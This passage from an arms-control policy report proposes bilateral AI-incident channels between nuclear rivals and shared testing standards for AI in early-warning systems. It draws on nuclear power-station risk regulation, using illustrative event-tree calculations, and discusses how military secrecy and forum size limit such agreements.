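Governments should start with bilateral arrangements, because an incident message is useful as soon as one rival sends it and the other reads it. China and the United States have the best opportunity, since they have already agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. India and Pakistan could extend their 2005 agreement without an outside forum.

Staffed centres would handle most incidents better than a direct line between presidents. A duty officer can send a routine report about a lost drone at any hour, while a call from a president would itself cause alarm. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) traces the American and Russian centres to a proposal by Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner that the two sides voluntarily exchange information on actions the other might misinterpret.

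The P5 could then agree on a common message format and link their centres. They have been slow to do anything similar. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Mapping Nuclear Risk Reduction Implementation Pathways* (January 2023) found that the P5 had praised crisis communications in public but taken no concrete steps to strengthen them.

The NPT could encourage the scheme but not run it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *RevCon Ended Without Consensus. Risk Reduction Did Not* (2026) reports that 50 states backed a Swiss-led statement on risk reduction at the 2026 conference, and that the failed draft mentioned crisis communications. The institute concludes that the political will exists, but it is promoting its own system, and a mention in an unadopted draft is weak evidence of will among the nine nuclear-armed states.

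A state that receives a message could check it only to a limited extent, but better than it could check a declaration, because it can compare the message with what its own sensors and network staff have seen.

### Shared testing standards for AI in early warning

Unlike the other measures, a testing standard can benefit a state even if no other state adopts it. If the United States finds that its warning software fails when an enemy jams a satellite, and fixes the fault, everyone is safer whether or not Russia runs the same test. The states that matter most are those with their own large warning networks, above all Russia and the United States, and China as it builds one.

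Few such tests seem to exist. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) reports that participants at a February 2025 workshop knew of no process or metrics for judging proposals to put AI into American nuclear command. They wanted officials to compare AI with other ways of giving a president more time, including changes in doctrine. A standard that measured only the software's accuracy would leave out that comparison.

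#### What civil nuclear safety offers

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, propose borrowing from the rules for nuclear power stations. American regulators at first mostly prescribed equipment, such as backup safety systems. After a major study in 1975 and the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, they increasingly calculated how likely different accidents were, an approach called "risk-informed" regulation. It is combined with "performance-based" rules, which set a result and let the operator decide how to achieve it. The regulator illustrates this with a rule that a parachute must open above 5,000 feet, whether the skydiver pulls a cord or a device opens it automatically.

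In 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a benchmark of fewer than one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation. Saltini and Pan suggest that states could set a similar limit for accidental nuclear launches, such as a probability below one in ten million per year.

They would estimate the risk with an event tree, which starts from a fault and follows what happens if each safeguard works or fails. Take some invented numbers. A warning model reports an attack that isn't happening once every ten years. Other sensors fail to correct it one time in 100, officers who check the original data miss the error one time in 100, and the leader then orders a launch one time in ten:

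0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.000001 a year

That is a rate of one accidental launch in a million years, ten times the proposed limit. To meet the limit, the government would have to improve a safeguard or remove the model.

But the officers' chance of catching an error depends on what they have already seen. If the other sensors appear to confirm the attack, the officers may be far more likely to believe it. Suppose they then miss the error half the time:

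0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.00005 a year

The risk is now one in 20,000 years, or 500 times the limit, though the software and sensors are the same. The result depends heavily on how people behave in a crisis, which is the input testers know least about. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that such methods handle human and organisational factors poorly.

Experience cannot confirm such a low risk either. The nine states have held nuclear weapons for a combined total of roughly 500 years without an accidental launch. By a standard statistical rule, that record shows with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below about 3 in 500, or 0.6 per cent a year for each state, which is 60,000 times the proposed limit. Reactor engineers face the same problem with rare accidents, but they can base their calculations on long failure records for pumps and valves.

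So the final figure would deserve little trust, but the exercise could still be worthwhile because officials would have to list the ways in which a false alarm could reach a leader and identify which safeguards depend on the same data. Saltini and Pan argue that if governments find they cannot calculate the risk, they will at least have learned how little a promise of human control guarantees.

A performance-based rule is in tension with that promise, however, because it permits any design that meets the target, which in principle could include a system with no human in it. States would need to keep human control as a fixed requirement alongside the calculation. Power-station regulators similarly require several layers of protection, however good the figures look.

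#### How secrecy limits the analogy

A nuclear power regulator can order an operator to hand over designs and test results, and operators in different countries tell one another about faults. Of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea are parties to the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety, under which governments review one another's reports on their nuclear power stations. This openness is possible because knowing about a faulty valve in a French power station would not help Russia militarily.

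A completed event tree for a warning centre would show an enemy which sensor to blind and which error the officers tend to miss. No government would give it to a rival, and many would hesitate to share it with an ally. Even a single published risk figure would be hard to interpret, because outsiders could not see how the government had calculated it.

States can still share a testing method. The Federation of American Scientists' workshop found that officials and outsiders could do much of the conceptual work without classified information. Experts could agree on a set of test scenarios, such as sunlight on clouds or a training tape left in the computer, and on which results to record. These would need to include missed attacks as well as false alarms, because a military can always reduce one by accepting more of the other. Each government would then run the tests on its own systems and keep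 the results secret.

Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states which already cooperate could develop common ways of assessing AI risks. The United Kingdom and the United States are an obvious pair. A UN expert group could write a public version using an imaginary warning system. Saltini and Pan propose that China and the United States start, then bring in others through the P5 process and the NPT. But the two rivals would be starting with the most secret of the four subjects, which allies would find easier to work on together.

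National governments would have to adopt the standard in any case, because only they can refuse to buy a system that fails. As a model for rules that could also work in secret, Su and colleagues point to the European Union's AI Act, which puts heavier duties on providers of riskier civilian systems. The most likely obstacle is therefore that a defence ministry will not want its own regulator, let alone a foreign one, to examine its warning centre.

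### Does wide membership make for thin content?

Larger forums seem to produce vaguer texts. The General Assembly, with 193 member states, adopted a resolution that does not define control or oversight, while two navies agreed in 1972 on where crews may point their guns. A larger forum includes more governments that might object to any given detail.

But small forums can be just as vague. The promise that Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima was a single sentence, and the P5's best-known statement repeats a sentence from 1985. Having few members makes specific commitments possible, but it doesn't give rivals a reason to make them.

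Some large groups have also agreed on detailed rules. The Hague Code has 145 members and calls for them to announce individual launches. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members, long technical annexes, and inspectors who can visit private factories. The ICRC (2026) cites the CCW's ban on blinding lasers as proof that early regulation can work.

These exceptions have different causes. A missile launch is visible, so announcing it reveals little. Hardly any armed force depended on blinding lasers, and the protocol bans only lasers designed to blind, so armies can keep the many others they use for aiming. The chemical treaty required states to give up weapons and let inspectors in, but the United States and Russia wanted to get rid of their stocks, and inspectors could take samples. The size of the group seems to matter less than whether states would have to expose a weakness or lose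 something they value.

By this standard, notices of autonomous vehicle tests could be both detailed and nearly universal. All nine nuclear-armed states could sign a declaration on human control only if it stayed short, because the detail concerns warning centres. A group of any size could adopt a precise ban on nuclear torpedoes, provided Russia agreed to it.

States also need not adopt a measure in the forum where it was proposed. In 1962 the United States put its hotline proposal to a committee of eighteen nations, but only two governments had to accept it. In autumn 2027, a country without nuclear weapons could circulate a one-page form for reporting AI incidents in the First Committee. China and the United States could then use the form in their own channel, even if neither voted for it.
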